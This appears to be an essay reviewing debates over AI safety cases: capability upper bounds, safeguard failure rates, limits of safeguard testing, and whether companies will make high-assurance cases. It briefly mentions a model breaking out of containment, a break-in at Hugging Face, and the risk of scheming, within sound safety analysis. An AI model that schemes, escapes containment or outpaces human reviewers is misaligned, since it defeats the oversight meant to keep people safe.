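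A developer who assumes that a model has a dangerous capability no longer has to prove that it doesn't. Lee and colleagues list several other claims that could support a safety case instead. The developer can argue that it restricts who uses the system and for what, that it enforces containment or isolation, or that the system adds little risk compared with a reference system.

Comparing each model with a reference system can miss a gradual increase in risk if each model becomes the reference for the next. Ten releases that each add 10% to the risk would multiply it by 2.6, even though each passed the comparison.

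Safeguards reduce the need for a precise capability estimate, but their estimated failure rate has to hold if the model is dangerous. If a model has a 20% chance of being above the threshold for dangerous capability and its safeguards fail 5% of the time, the overall risk is 1%. If testers measured that 5% on a weaker model, and the safeguards fail half the time against one above the threshold, the risk is 10%. A developer who relies on containment therefore still needs an upper estimate of the model's skill at breaking out. The break-in at Hugging Face followed an underestimate of that skill.

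The problem that Barnett and Thiergart describe also affects tests of safeguards. A developer who claims that a safeguard works is claiming that no attack will defeat it, but testers try only a few attacks. Aeroplane testers, by contrast, ask whether a plane can do something useful, such as fly a given distance, which a successful flight shows. Barrett and colleagues add that when the safeguard is human oversight, an AI may produce more than people can review, and that reviewers tire of alerts and come to trust the machine.

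Safeguards have the advantage that a developer designs them and can add more layers, whereas nobody designed the model's skills one by one. Feakins and colleagues would intervene earlier, for instance by changing how developers train a model so that it is less able to help with chemical or biological weapons. Barrett and colleagues agree that testing a finished model can't be enough where the stakes are high, and also want evidence about the developer's processes and organisation.

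### Whether anyone will make a high-assurance safety case

A high-assurance safety case is a thorough, auditable argument that the chance of catastrophe is very low. Some AI safety researchers doubt that companies will produce one for the most capable systems. A company would have to protect its model from the best state-backed hackers and rule out scheming, and it may not manage either in time. If the available evidence left a 3% chance of catastrophe from scheming, the company would need further evidence that cut the odds about 30-fold to reach 0.1%. A company that paused until it had such evidence might wait for years while its competitors continued.

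Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro somewhat supports these doubts. The reviewers considered it unusually explicit for a public document, but it gave no confidence level and didn't quantify the remaining risks. They couldn't tell whether the company had used it to decide on deployment. One round of review took six people three months, working about one day a week. Over three months, a time horizon that doubles every four months grows by 68%.

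Feakins and colleagues discuss a related objection from the researcher Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. They reply that making a safety case properly includes collecting evidence of risk from the start of development. This answers the complaint about one-sided documents, but not the doubt that companies would wait for a strong safety case.

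### Whether showing what a model can do is enough

L Rudolf L questions whether policymakers need upper bounds at all. A developer who claims a bound has to show that the model won't do something dangerous in any set-up. Showing one set-up in which it does is much easier, and might be enough to make governments act. On this view, evaluators should get very good at finding alarming demonstrations quickly. Barnett and Thiergart, who reject upper bounds, also find such results useful as a sign of the latest point at which someone must act.

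*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* supports using an upper bound for early warning. A capability that a model shows today only with help and ample resources may soon be common, so a best-case result gives institutions time to prepare.

The newsletter post *I do admit, it's not obvious developing this is helping?* complains that benchmark results don't convince policymakers "at all". Its author thinks the results' remaining value is in showing when AI could automate safety research and in putting upper bounds on capability for safety cases. Real incidents seem to be more persuasive, since OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules in 2026 after the break-in at Hugging Face.

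Demonstrated harm is a good reason to add a safeguard, but regulators would have poor grounds for omitting one just because no harm has been demonstrated. If they acted only on demonstrations, a model with a 9% chance of being above the threshold would go without safeguards until someone showed the harm.

### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement is about five questions. The table shows which answers favour relying on an upper bound and which favour something else.

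| Question | Favours an upper bound | Favours another approach |
|---|---|---|
| Do failures in tested set-ups say much about untested ones? | Yes, if performance changes smoothly or the model lacks a skill no tool can supply | No, if one prompt or tool can transform it |
| Who would use the dangerous ability? | People with fewer resources than the testers | A state, or the model itself, so safeguards have to carry more of the case |
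| How do the costs of the two errors compare? | Harm far exceeds the cost of safeguards | The costs are similar, so a realistic estimate serves better |
| Can analysts agree on the inputs to a probability? | No, so they agree on a cautious limit instead | Yes, so they can publish the probability itself |
| Who has to prove the case? | The developer, before leaving out a safeguard | Critics, by demonstrating the danger |

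More testing can show how often better elicitation overturns an earlier failure, but it can't settle the choice of who should bear the risk while the evidence is incomplete.
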